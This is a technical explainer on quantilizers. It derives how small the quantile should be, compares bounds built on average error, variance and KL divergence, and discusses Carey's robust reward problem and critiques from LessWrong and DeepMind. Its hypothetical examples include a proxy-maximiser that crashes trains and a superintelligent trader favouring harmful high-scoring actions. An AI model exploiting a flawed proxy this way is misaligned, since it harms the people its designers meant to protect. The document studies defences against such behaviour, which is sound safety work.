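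A reader of Gillen's post objected more generally that almost any sensible way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality does little to justify a method until someone shows that the problem is the right one. This applies to quantilizers too. Taylor's theorem is a strong reason to use them when the designers know only a limit on the average error, and a weaker reason when they know more.

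How useful trimming is also depends on the agent's task. Another person replying to Altair accepted it for simple jobs such as stacking blocks, where a 99th-percentile action is good enough and most of the danger lies in freakish actions near the 99.99th percentile. It is less useful for curing cancer, because success would require something that people almost never do. In a discussion of *Explained simply: quantilizers*, one reader suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile. Another doubted that this would help much, expecting that range to include bad actions too in most cases.

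## How small should the quantile be?

A smaller q raises the average score of a quantilizer's actions, but also raises the limit on their expected hidden cost, k/q. Write G(q) for the guaranteed value, which combines the two (this is not the probability G from the definition of a quantilizer):

G(q) = E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k/q.

The best q is the one that makes G(q) as large as possible.

### The best quantile for a given k

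The same quantity can be written as a single fraction:

G(q) = (q E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k)/q.

If the designers widen the quantile slightly, the added actions all score about t, the threshold. As with any average, G(q) rises if t is above it and falls if t is below it, so dG/dq = (t − G(q))/q. The designers should therefore keep widening the quantile while t is above G(q), and stop at the best q, where the guaranteed value G(q) equals t.

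Setting G(q) equal to t and multiplying by q gives a condition on the threshold:

E<sub>γ</sub>[max(0, U − t)] = k.

The left side is the average amount by which actions drawn from γ exceed the threshold, counting those that fall short as zero. The designers should set the threshold so that this average excess equals the average hidden cost.

Rockafellar's formula for tail averages confirms that no other q does better. It implies that, for any number C,

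G(q) ≤ C + (1/q) (E<sub>γ</sub>[max(0, U − C)] − k).

If C is the score at which the average excess equals k, the bracket is zero, so G(q) is at most C for every q. G(q) equals C when the quantilizer keeps exactly the actions that score above C.

The average excess shrinks as the threshold rises. It is largest at the lowest score in γ, where it equals the mean score minus the lowest score. If k is at least this large, widening the quantile raises the guaranteed value all the way to q = 1, so imitation is best. The guaranteed value is then the mean score minus k, which is no higher than the lowest score.

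In the hundred-plan example, the top q fraction has an average score of 100.5 − 50q when q is a whole number of per cent. With k = 2,

G(q) = 100.5 − 50q − 2/q.

The guaranteed value peaks at 80.5 when q = 20%, which is the best reply to the adversary in Taylor's game. That value lies between the lowest score this quantilizer keeps, 81, and the highest it discards, 80. The peak is fairly flat. Halving or doubling q lowers the guarantee to 75.5, and dividing or multiplying q by four lowers it to 58. Imitation (q = 100%) would be best only if k were at least 49.5, about half the range of scores.

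### A bell-shaped score

With many possible actions, a bell curve may be a more natural model of the scores. Suppose the scores of actions drawn from γ follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01. The average excess equals k at a threshold of about 1.94, and about 2.6% of γ lies above that threshold. The best q is therefore about 0.026, which guarantees a value of about 1.94, compared with −0.01 for imitation.

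| q | Average proxy utility | k/q | Guaranteed value | Largest k at which the guarantee matches imitation's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.195 |
| 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.027 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 | 0.0034 |

Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.91 to the average score, and reducing it to 0.001 adds another 0.70. Each step multiplies the possible hidden cost by ten. Reducing q further, to one in a million, would add only about 1.6 more and multiply the possible hidden cost by a thousand. For small q, the average score grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln(1/q), far more slowly than the possible hidden cost, which grows as 1/q.

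A heavier upper tail justifies a smaller quantile. Suppose the lowest score is 1 and an action drawn from γ has a probability of 1/u² of scoring above u. The mean score is then 2, and the top q fraction averages 2/√q. With k = 0.01, the best q is one in 10,000 and the guaranteed value is 100. However, k = 0.01 is a much stronger assumption here. The top ten-thousandth of γ contributes 0.02 to the mean score, so the designers are assuming that at most half of this contribution is false. To justify that, they would need to know how accurate the scores are for actions that come up only about once in 10,000 draws.

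If the cut-off is set as a share of the best score, such as accepting any action within 10% of the maximum, q depends on how often draws from γ score that high. Among the hundred plans, 11 would qualify. In another problem, only one draw in a billion might qualify, and the hidden cost could be as much as a billion times the average.

### When the designers do not know k

The designers can work out everything in these calculations from U and γ, except k. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers need a principled limit on optimisation because they cannot locate in advance the point where more of it becomes harmful. In a quantilizer, q provides a limit, but choosing q well requires some of the knowledge they lack.

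Misestimating k is worse in one direction than in the other. Suppose the true k for the hundred plans is 2, and the designers choose the best q for the k they assume.

| Assumed k | Chosen q | Guaranteed value the designers calculate | Actual guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 98.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 90.5 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| 8 | 40% | 60.5 | 75.5 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.5 | 48.5 |

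Misestimating k by a factor of four loses five points in either direction. For larger errors, overestimating k is much safer, because at worst it turns the quantilizer into an imitator. In the bell-curve example, assuming a k ten times too high lowers the guaranteed value from 1.94 to about 1.39, while assuming one ten times too low lowers it to about −0.02.

Designers who are unsure about k can choose the q that suits the average of their estimates, weighted by probability. This q has the highest guaranteed value on average, because k/q is proportional to k. Suppose, in the bell-curve example, that they think k is 0.01 with a probability of 90% and 1 with a probability of 10%. The average is 0.109, and most of it comes from the small chance that k is 1. The best q is therefore about 0.2, instead of the 0.026 that would suit the most likely value of k.

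Testing can narrow the range, but slowly. If n independent draws from γ show no hidden cost, the designers can be about 95% confident that hidden costs occur in at most a fraction 3/n of draws from γ. The test doesn't limit how large those costs could be. If the designers also know that no hidden cost exceeds 100, they can conclude that k is at most 300/n, so they need 30,000 clean draws to support k = 0.01. Without a known maximum, no number of clean draws can bound k.

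A forum commenter worried that designers will always want to let an agent optimise a little more, since each step seems to do little damage, and will notice the threshold only after crossing it. The bell-curve table shows why this could happen. Lowering q from 0.026 to 0.01 raises the average score by 0.35 and lowers the guaranteed value by 0.27, but designers who don't know k can see only the rise in score.

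### Tasks that people rarely manage

A more basic objection is that useful work may need a very small q. This is clearest for a task that either succeeds or fails. Suppose that success has a score of B and failure a score of 0, and that an action drawn from γ succeeds with probability p. A quantilizer with q of at least p succeeds with probability p/q, so

G(q) = (pB − k)/q.

If pB is greater than k, the best q is p. The agent then always succeeds according to the proxy, and the guaranteed value is B − k/p. If pB is less than k, imitation is best and no quantilizer has a positive guaranteed value. So quantilizing makes sense only if γ's average benefit is greater than its average hidden cost.

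For some tasks, this test is easy to pass. One forum reader imagined people steering a coffee-making robot with a joystick and succeeding about half the time. A 50% quantilizer based on their behaviour would always make coffee, and its expected hidden cost would be at most twice theirs. But if γ consisted of random motor commands, almost every draw would fail to make coffee, so q would have to be extremely small.

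Curing cancer is much harder, even with people as the base. If one human attempt in a trillion would produce a cure, q has to be one in a trillion for reliable success. The average hidden harm of an attempt would then have to be less than a trillionth of the value of the cure. MIRI acknowledges that agents that avoid extraordinary strategies reduce both the benefits and the risks of very capable AI.

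### A maximiser with only a few bits

In November 2021, a post on LessWrong called the idea of quantilizers a failure. It argued that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a maximiser that can choose only among plans of about log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits. That is about 3.3 bits for q = 10%, 10 bits for one in a thousand and 20 bits for one in a million. According to the post, MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and had generally been dissatisfied with the idea, so quantilizers would be no improvement.

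The argument assumes that γ is a distribution over random strategies in which any particular n-bit plan has probability roughly 2<sup>−n</sup>. If q is no larger than the probability of the best n-bit plan, everything the quantilizer selects scores at least as well as that plan, so the quantilizer does at least as well as the n-bit maximiser.

To show the reverse, the post uses a numbered list of strategies produced by a pseudo-random generator that imitates draws from γ. About one strategy in every 1/q belongs to the top q fraction, so the first of them probably appears around position 1/q. Writing down its position takes about log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits, and a short program that recreates the list adds only a constant number. A maximiser with that total can therefore specify a strategy at least as good as one the quantilizer might draw.

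Both steps compare proxy scores, but two agents with equal scores can have very different hidden costs. For example, a maximiser with three bits can name eight of the hundred plans. If someone has assigned the eight names arbitrarily, plan 100 may be among them, in which case the maximiser always takes it and the hidden cost is 200. If the eight plans are instead a random selection from γ, plan 100 is included only 8% of the time, and the expected hidden cost is 16.

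The expected hidden cost of 16 is eight times the average, the same as for a 12.5% quantilizer. In general, an agent that draws N actions from γ and takes the best cannot choose any action more than N times as often as γ does, because the action must first appear in one of the N draws. So the equivalence does not remove the cost bound. The restricted maximiser has a similar bound if it chooses from random draws from γ, but may have none if it chooses from an arbitrary list. At the same expected hidden cost, the quantilizer has a higher average score, 94.2 compared with 89.8 for the best of eight random plans.

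*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the resulting trade-off between capability and safety for an agent that takes the best of several draws. With a single draw, the agent does what a good human would do. One reader of the LessWrong post made the similar point that a 25% quantilizer based on imitated human behaviour is equivalent to a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which serve as the random seed for the imitated human.

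The argument about bits shows how little selection a quantilizer adds. If a task needs 100 bits of selection beyond ordinary human behaviour, q has to be about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, and the hidden cost could be as much as 10<sup>30</sup> times the average. The bound still holds, but it is useless unless k is almost exactly zero.

### Is the loss of performance too high?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of how it intends to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider satisficers and quantilizers together. They expect such methods to reduce performance significantly, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, and they do not expect the methods to be worth that loss.

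The complaint about uniformity is fair. A quantilizer applies the same q whether or not its score is reliable, so it gives up performance even where there are no errors to avoid. But Shah and colleagues do not measure this loss. They also note that developers had not tested most methods for limiting optimisation in frontier systems, and call for more experiments on the trade-off between safety and performance.

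Their main remedy for a flawed goal is better oversight, which means detecting bad behaviour more reliably so that training can penalise it. This would also reduce the performance lost by quantilizing, because a more accurate score has a lower k and so allows a smaller q. In the bell-curve example, lowering k from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the best q from about 18% to about 0.3% and raises the guaranteed value from 0.90 to 2.72.

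The loss of performance also matters less for tasks that need only a modest improvement on what people do. On the bell curve, a 10% quantilizer has an average score of 1.75, which people reach in about one attempt in 25. An agent that averaged that score would be valuable in many jobs, and its expected hidden cost would be at most ten times that of an ordinary attempt.

Some recent theory gives reasons to accept a loss of performance. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which developers check that an agent's values nearly match human values before releasing it. The agent's values are called catastrophic if optimising them without limit would always drive expected human value to its minimum. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect by human standards, a check that tolerates even one wrongly valued state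 can let catastrophic values through. In a continuous version of the model, any such check can let them through unless it demands an exact match.

Cross and colleagues conclude that developers should consider designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, rather than rely on training alone. Their theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the check, but not how likely training is to produce such values. The theorems also concern unlimited optimisation, and do not show how much it must be limited.

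One of their examples shows that the right amount of optimisation can be very small. An agent controls two railway switches. Sending both trains straight ahead has a value to humans of 0.9, turning only one has a value of 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and turning both causes a crash, with a value of 0. The agent's score matches these values except that it gives the crash a 1, so a maximiser always crashes the trains.

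Suppose human signallers send both trains straight ahead 97% of the time and choose each of the other three settings 1% of the time. The average hidden cost is then 0.01. The best quantilizer has q = 98%, which discards only the two slow settings and raises the guaranteed value from 0.884 to about 0.891. A 10% quantilizer would crash the trains one time in ten, and its expected true utility of 0.81 would be worse than that of imitation. The signallers already do almost as well as possible, so a smaller quantile can improve on them very little.

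## What must be true of the proxy's errors for the guarantee to hold?

The guarantee depends on k, the designers' upper bound on the average hidden cost. Hidden cost counts only overstatement, where an action is worse than its score. Discussions of quantilizers often refer more loosely to the proxy's average error, which could mean any of these quantities:

- the average overstatement, E<sub>γ</sub>[max(0, U − V)];
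- the average absolute error, E<sub>γ</sub>[|U − V|], which counts overstatement and understatement alike;
- the net error, E<sub>γ</sub>[U − V], in which understatement cancels overstatement.

Suppose γ gives two plans equal probability, and the proxy overstates the value of one by 10 and understates the value of the other by 10. The average absolute error is 10, the average overstatement is 5 and the net error is zero. These quantities always follow this order from largest to smallest, so limiting the absolute error to k is the strongest assumption and limiting the net error to k is the weakest.

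Taylor's January 2016 post limits the absolute error. Carey limits the net error and also restricts individual errors. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant assume that the average error is below some threshold, without specifying how to count it. They presumably do not mean the net error, because they conclude that an action drawn at random from the trusted distribution is unlikely to have a large error, which would not follow if errors could cancel.

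### What each limit guarantees

If the average overstatement is at most k, the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k/q, as before. But imitation can still do far better if the proxy understates a low-scoring action. Suppose plan 1, the lowest-scoring of the hundred plans, has a true utility of one million because of a benefit the designers forgot to score. Imitation takes plan 1 one time in a hundred, so its expected true utility is about 10,000, while the 10% quantilizer never takes it and still gets 75.5.

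Rohin Shah, lead author of the Google DeepMind report that expressed doubt about whether quantilizers are worth the loss of performance, is not very worried about missing benefits of this kind. People who know about a benefit can notice that it has disappeared, turn the agent off and correct U. They would not notice the loss of a benefit they never knew about, but Shah considers that acceptable. His answer is reasonable as long as people can do without the benefit until they find the mistake.

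A limit on the absolute error is enough for a comparison with imitation. Write e(a) for the error U(a) − V(a), and ρ(a) for the probability ratio Q(a)/γ(a). Then

E<sub>Q</sub>[V] − E<sub>γ</sub>[V] = (E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − E<sub>γ</sub>[U]) − E<sub>γ</sub>[(ρ − 1)e].

The first bracket on the right is the gain in score. In the last term, ρ is between 0 and 1/q, so the factor ρ − 1 is between −1 and 1/q − 1. If q is at most 1/2, then 1/q − 1 is at least 1, and the factor is never larger than 1/q − 1 in either direction. The last term is therefore at most k(1/q − 1), which gives

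E<sub>Q</sub>[V] ≥ E<sub>γ</sub>[V] + (E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − E<sub>γ</sub>[U]) − k(1/q − 1).

So the quantilizer can fall below imitation by at most k(1/q − 1) minus its gain in score. The earlier comparison with imitation had the same form but required a proxy that never understates V, whereas this one allows errors in both directions. With k = 2, the 10% quantilizer beats imitation by at least 27 in expectation, whichever plans the errors affect.

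For q between 1/2 and 1, the most damaging error is to understate the value of an action that the quantilizer discards. An 80% quantilizer discards plans 1 to 20. If the proxy understates plan 1's value by 200, imitation gains 2 on average and the quantilizer gains nothing. The formula k(1/q − 1) would allow a difference of only 0.5, but the correct limit in this range is k. Designers who want to be sure of beating imitation therefore have no reason to choose a q between 1/2 and 1, because lowering it to 1/2 raises the average score and leaves the limit at k. Liu and colleagues also prove a result comparing an agent with a trusted reference agent, but it uses the correlation between the proxy and the true reward instead of a limit on the average error.

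A limit on the proxy's net error alone does not put a lower bound on the quantilizer's expected true utility. Suppose the proxy overstates plan 100 by X and understates plan 1 by X. The net error is zero, and imitation has an expected true utility of 50.5 however large X is. The 10% quantilizer takes plan 100 one time in ten and never takes plan 1, so its expected true utility is 95.5 − X/10. If X is one million, that is about −99,900.

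| What is at most k | Floor on the quantilizer's expected true utility | How far it can fall below imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement | E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k/q | No limit |
| Average absolute error | E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k/q | k(1/q − 1) less the gain in score, for q ≤ 1/2 |
| Net error | None | No limit |

Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate the average error. The method depends on which error designers need. They can estimate the net error by comparing the average score of past human work with how well that work turned out overall, without judging any single action. To estimate the average overstatement or the absolute error, they have to judge actions one at a time, because actions that turned out better than their scores could otherwise offset those that turned out worse. If a company finds that its staff have, on balance, done as much good as their performance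 scores suggested, it has shown only that the net error is small, which is not enough to justify quantilizing.

People who know how the score works can also make k very large. In an online discussion of Carey's analysis, one participant imagined a school that hires a teacher at random from those with the best test results. This works if the teachers' results include only a limited amount of what the participant called counterfeit performance. But if every teacher already exploits the tests as much as they can, there may be no useful limit on it, and the base distribution is full of the errors that quantilizing is supposed to contain.

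### Carey's robust reward problem

Carey worked out which rule is best when the designers can limit the net error and also know something about how large individual errors can be. Carey calls the setting a *robust reward problem*. It consists of a set of actions, an explicit reward, a set of possible implicit rewards and a distribution of human demonstrations. The explicit reward is the proxy, U, and the demonstrations provide γ. The implicit reward of an action is V − U, the part of its true utility that the agent cannot see. Writing I(a) for this unseen reward, Carey calls the demonstrations *k-adequate* if

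E<sub>γ</sub>[I] ≥ −k,

which is another way of limiting the net error to k. As in Taylor's game, the best rule is the one with the highest guaranteed value. Which rule that is depends on whether the unseen reward has an upper limit, a lower limit or no limit.

**Unseen reward with an upper limit.** Suppose no action is more than b better than its score. A quantilizer then has the best guarantee:

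E<sub>Q</sub>[V] ≥ E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k/q − b(1/q − 1).

A short way to prove this is to add b to every score. The ranking does not change, so the quantilizer behaves as before, but the new scores are never below V, and their average hidden cost is at most k + b. The ordinary guarantee then gives a lower bound of E<sub>Q</sub>[U] + b − (k + b)/q, which is the formula above. No other rule has a better guarantee, because adding b turns the problem into the game that Taylor solved.

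If b is zero, the formula is Taylor's original guarantee. One task in Carey's experiments, a pinball game whose score lacks only a penalty for trapping the ball, meets this condition by construction. A positive b weakens the guarantee quickly. For the hundred plans with k = 2, the 10% quantilizer's guaranteed value is 75.5 if b is 0, 30.5 if b is 5 and −14.5 if b is 10. Designers can recover some of the lost value by choosing q as if the average hidden cost were k + b. With b = 5, the best q is about 37%, which guarantees about 68.

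**Unseen reward with only a lower limit.** Suppose that no action is more than L worse than its score, where L is larger than k, but that unseen benefits can be arbitrarily large. The adversary can put an enormous benefit on an action that the quantilizer discards. This offsets a loss of L on every action that the quantilizer keeps, so the quantilizer guarantees only E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − L. A maximiser risks the same loss but has a higher score, so it guarantees max U − L. An imitator guarantees E<sub>γ</sub>[U] − k, because it takes every action as often as γ does and so cannot miss the benefit.

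| Largest possible loss, L | Imitation | 10% quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| 200 | 48.5 | −104.5 | −100 |

For the hundred plans with k = 2, the 10% quantilizer never has the best guarantee. Maximising has the best guarantee if L is below 51.5, and imitation does if L is above 51.5.

To show that no rule does better than both, take any rule P and let λ be its lowest probability ratio for any action in γ. Following P is then the same as imitating with probability λ and otherwise following some rule that never takes a particular action, a<sub>0</sub>. The adversary puts a loss of L on every action except a<sub>0</sub>, and gives a<sub>0</sub> just enough benefit to bring the average under γ to −k. The expected true utility of P is then at most

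λ(E<sub>γ</sub>[U] − k) + (1 − λ)(max U − L).

This is a weighted average of the guarantees for imitating and maximising, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Carey's theorem wrongly states that it cannot exceed either of them, but a weighted average can exceed the smaller one. Imitation is itself a counterexample, since with L = 200 it guarantees 48.5 while maximising guarantees −100. The corrected theorem still supports Carey's conclusion that either imitating or maximising has the best guarantee.

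The quantilizer does badly here because a limit on the net error allows unseen benefits to offset unseen losses. If the designers can directly limit the average overstatement to k, the floor of E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k/q holds again, even if unseen benefits are unlimited.

If the unseen reward has no limit, only imitation has a guarantee. By k-adequacy, its expected true utility is at least E<sub>γ</sub>[U] − k. Any other rule takes some action more often than γ does and another less often. The adversary can put a loss on the overused action and a benefit on the underused one, sized so that they cancel in expectation under γ. Under the other rule, the expected loss exceeds the expected benefit, so the adversary can make the rule's expected true utility arbitrarily low by scaling both up.

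Even a tiny departure from γ can cause an arbitrarily large average loss. Suppose a rule picks plan 100 with probability 1.1% instead of 1%, picks plan 1 with probability 0.9% instead of 1%, and otherwise imitates γ. If the proxy overstates plan 100 by X and understates plan 1 by X, the rule loses X/500 on average, and X has no limit.

### Butterfly effects

Taylor raised a related worry in 2015 about small choices that have large consequences. For example, someone who leaves home a minute late might avoid a fatal accident or cause one. Perhaps most ordinary actions eventually turn out very good or very bad, and γ seems harmless only because the good and the bad cancel. A quantilizer might then keep most of the harm while losing the benefits that balanced it. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

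Suppose half of the hundred plans have an unseen benefit of 1,000 and the others have an unseen loss of 1,000. Imitation still has an expected true utility of 50.5. But the average overstatement is 500, so the floor for the 10% quantilizer is 95.5 − 5,000, or −4,904.5. With k that high, the formula for the best q gives q = 1, which is imitation.

The actual result depends on how the effects are distributed among the high-scoring plans. The 10% quantilizer gets 95.5 if the top ten plans include five of each kind, but −904.5 if all ten carry the loss.

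An agent that cannot foresee butterfly effects cannot select for or against them, so there is no particular reason to expect the harmful ones to collect at the top of its ranking. Taylor was concerned about a superintelligence that could predict them. A superintelligent trader might work out that an ordinary-looking purchase would start a chain of events ending in a large profit. It would rank such purchases highly regardless of their other effects. If profitable chains of events tend to harm other people, the top of the ranking will contain a disproportionate amount of harm.

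Shah's suggestion of correcting U once people notice a missing benefit does not help much here, because the harm may come years later and nobody could trace it to one purchase. Designers can reduce the problem by letting V cover only consequences they can check, such as what happens inside a factory over the next month. The average hidden cost may then be small enough for a useful guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover anything outside the factory or after that month. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

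### When high scores come only with high costs

A quantilizer can also perform badly without any butterfly effects. To analyse how, Stuart Armstrong plots each action's hidden cost against its proxy utility. In the favourable case, the graph has a large mass of mediocre actions with low costs, a smaller group with good scores and low costs, and a very thin tip where both scores and costs are extreme. With a suitable q, the agent chooses mostly from the second group. If q is too large, it mostly takes mediocre actions, and if q is too small, it chooses only from the tip.

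In the unfavourable case, a high score always comes with a high hidden cost. Armstrong considers quantilizing completely unsuitable here, and blames the choice of proxy. For example, suppose the scores of the hundred plans are accurate up to 50, but each point above 50 lowers true utility by one. Plan 60 then has a true utility of 40, and plan 100 has zero. The 10% quantilizer's expected true utility is 4.5, compared with 25 for imitation.

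This does not contradict Taylor's theorem. The average hidden cost in this example is 25.5, and designers who knew that would choose a q of about 71%, which gives an expected true utility of about 29. But the scores and γ are the same as in the original example, where the best q was 20%. The agent cannot tell the two cases apart because it sees only one axis of Armstrong's graph.

Armstrong suggests designing the task so that many safe actions score highly. An agent meant to make one paperclip could have its score capped at one, and the designers could leave it some robot arms and simple machinery for melting and stretching steel. If one safe plan almost certainly succeeds, many small variations on it probably succeed too, so the top of the ranking will include ordinary plans as well as freakish ones. The designers have to judge that a safe plan exists, and Armstrong admits that such judgements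 can be wrong. People can be fairly confident that they know how to make a paperclip, but they have much less reason to be confident about how to cure cancer.

### Which tasks meet the conditions

Carey, drawing on Taylor's work, lists what a task needs for quantilizing to be a good choice:

- It is enough for the agent to do somewhat better than a human demonstrator, so q does not have to be very small.
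- People have put everything important either into the score or into their demonstrations.
- The agent does not make enormous unseen benefits less frequent.
- The score rises steeply enough among fairly common actions to make it worth departing from imitation.

Given a value for k, designers can use U and γ to check in advance how steep the score is. If it is nearly flat, quantilizing adds risk for almost no gain. Even a steep score does not justify shrinking q towards zero when there are very many actions and k is positive. Carey points out that the average score would have to grow at least as fast as 1/q to keep up with the possible hidden cost, and that this could happen only if the average score under γ were infinite.

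The condition about enormous benefits is much harder to check, because the designers do not know what the benefits are. It matters less if they have limited the average overstatement and want only a floor, but they need it if they also want to be sure that the agent is not much worse than the people it replaces.

Carey was unsure whether any important real task meets all four conditions, and thought experiments would have to settle it. A quantilizer can still work well in practice on a task that doesn't meet them. In Carey's tests, quantilizers did best on a simulated hopping robot, for which the theory gives no guarantee.

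For an agent with a fully general task and no supervision, Carey thinks the realistic assumption is that unseen reward has no limit in either direction, since the agent's actions could do astronomical good or harm. Under that assumption, only imitation has a guarantee. Carey takes some consolation from this, because it supports projects that imitate human reasoning, such as brain emulation or splitting a hard question into small ones that a simulated person could answer. Such systems could think much faster than people, but a drawback is that they would probably not think better.

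## Do limits on the spread of the errors give a tighter guarantee?

A quantilizer's expected error can reach k/q because a limit of k on the average error allows all of the error to come from a few rare actions, and the quantilizer may select exactly those. If the designers also know that the errors vary little, or that very large errors are extremely rare, they can prove a limit that grows more slowly as q shrinks.

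### Using the variance

Let e(a) = U(a) − V(a) be the error of an action, ē its average under γ, and σ its standard deviation under γ. As before, ρ(a) = Q(a)/γ(a) is the probability ratio, which averages 1 under γ. The quantilizer's expected error then exceeds the imitator's by

E<sub>Q</sub>[e] − ē = E<sub>γ</sub>[(ρ − 1)(e − ē)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of e − ē is σ², so

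E<sub>Q</sub>[e] − ē ≤ σ√χ², where χ² = E<sub>γ</sub>[(ρ − 1)²].

χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* of the rule from γ. It can stay small even when the largest probability ratio is very large, as long as the actions with large ratios are rare enough. For a quantilizer, ρ is 1/q on a fraction q of γ and zero on the rest, so ρ² averages 1/q and χ² is 1/q − 1. Ties at the threshold can only lower χ². The quantilizer's expected error therefore exceeds the imitator's by at most σ√(1/q − 1), which is 3σ for q = 10%. The quantilizer beats imitation in expectation whenever its gain in score is larger than this bound.

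This argument allows errors in both directions. Limiting only the net error gives no floor, but also limiting the variance restores the floor, because huge errors must then be very rare.

The variance limit is sometimes looser than the ratio cap. In the hundred-plan example, the single loss of 200 gives a σ of about 19.9, so the variance limit on the 10% quantilizer's expected hidden cost is about 62, while the ratio cap is 20. If the score instead overstated half of the plans by 4 and was accurate for the others, the average hidden cost would still be 2, but σ would be 2 and the variance limit would fall to 8. When the average hidden cost is k, the variance limit is tighter than the ratio cap of k/q only if σ is less than k√(1/q − 1).

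### Thin tails

Taylor's original bound holds for any non-negative cost, so it can also be applied to a power of the error. For example, the average of (e − ē)<sup>4</sup> under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times its average under γ. Taking the fourth root gives a limit on the expected error that grows only as 1/q<sup>1/4</sup>.

An exponential works even better. Errors are *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if their extremes are about as rare as on a bell curve of that width. Formally,

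E<sub>γ</sub>[exp(s(e − ē))] ≤ exp(s²σ²/2), for every number s.

(This σ is never smaller than the standard deviation.) An exponential is never negative, so its average under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the right-hand side. The exponential of an average is also never larger than the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by a positive s gives

E<sub>Q</sub>[e] − ē ≤ ln(1/q)/s + sσ²/2.

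The best choice of s reduces the right-hand side to σ√(2 ln(1/q)).

For rules other than quantilizers, ln(1/q) is replaced by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of ln ρ over the rule's own choices. The two are equal for a quantilizer, because its choices all have a ratio ρ of 1/q. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the general limit, σ√(2 KL). A second version covers somewhat heavier tails, like those of a gamma distribution, and adds c × KL, where c measures how heavy the tail is. For a 1% quantilizer, this second limit is about 3.0σ + 4.6c.

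The more the designers know about the errors under γ, the weaker the limit on departures from γ can be.

| What the designers know | Departure they must limit | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden cost is at most k | Largest probability ratio | 10k | 100k | 1,000k |
| Errors have standard deviation σ | Chi-squared divergence | 3σ | 9.9σ | 31.6σ |
| Errors are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ | KL divergence | 2.1σ | 3.0σ | 3.7σ |

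The first row limits the whole expected hidden cost, and the other two limit the increase over the average error.

The difference greatly affects the choice of q. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The next table gives the improvement over imitation that each assumption guarantees.

| q | Gain in score | Guaranteed improvement, known variance | Guaranteed improvement, sub-Gaussian errors |
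|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −2.31 | 1.15 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | −12.4 | 1.51 |

If the designers know only the variance of the errors, the best q is about 25%. If they know that the errors are sub-Gaussian, the guarantee keeps improving as q shrinks, so the calculation gives them no reason to stop lowering it. But the sub-Gaussian assumption concerns errors that might appear once in a million draws, which ordinary testing never reaches.

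The limit on departures cannot be much weaker than a KL limit. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) proves that a class of weaker divergences cannot limit the change in the average of any unbounded quantity. Total variation, the amount of probability that a rule moves from some actions to others, belongs to this class. A rule that moves 1% of its probability to a single extreme action has a total variation of about 0.01 however rare that action was, so the error there could be any size.

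### From a KL penalty to a quantilizer

A single family of measures, the *Rényi divergences*, connects these limits. For a rule P and a number α above 1, the divergence is

D<sub>α</sub> = ln(E<sub>P</sub>[ρ<sup>α−1</sup>])/(α − 1).

As α approaches 1, D<sub>α</sub> approaches the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. For a quantilizer, it equals ln(1/q) at every α. Designers who use a quantilizer therefore get whichever guarantee the errors allow, without having to know in advance which one applies.

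This lowers a quantilizer's average score. On the bell curve, a 10% quantilizer averages 1.75, while the best rule with the same chi-squared divergence averages about 1.87 and the best rule with the same KL divergence averages 2.15. That last rule makes an action with a score of 4.15 about 700 times as likely as it is under γ, whereas the quantilizer never makes any action more than ten times as likely.

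Taylor has suggested training an agent to maximise E<sub>P</sub>[U] − λD<sub>α</sub>, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With α = 1, this gives the exponential reweighting of γ described earlier. With α = ∞, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio, so the best rule is a quantilizer with the q that maximises E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − λ ln(1/q). For the hundred plans, λ = 5 gives q = 10%. Values of α between 1 and ∞ give rules between these two.

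Because of the logarithm, this penalty is milder at small q than the k/q term in Taylor's game, so the designers still have to account for k when they choose λ. In that game, q = 10% is the best reply only if k is 0.5.

Taylor's example of a Sudoku program shows a drawback of using a finite α. The program learns to fill in puzzles by imitating people, but imitation alone rarely solves them. With a finite α, training may make some ways of filling in the grid vastly more likely than they were under imitation alone, so the program may solve puzzles in a way that no person would. An approximate quantilizer cannot do this, but it will also rarely solve a puzzle unless λ is very small.

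Mroueh also gives a bound for α below 1, which uses the tails of the reward under both the trained model and the original one. It can be tighter than the KL bound for some rules, but never for a quantilizer. A quantilizer's D<sub>α</sub> is the same at every α, so the formula only adds a positive term to the KL bound.

### When the proxy correlates with the goal

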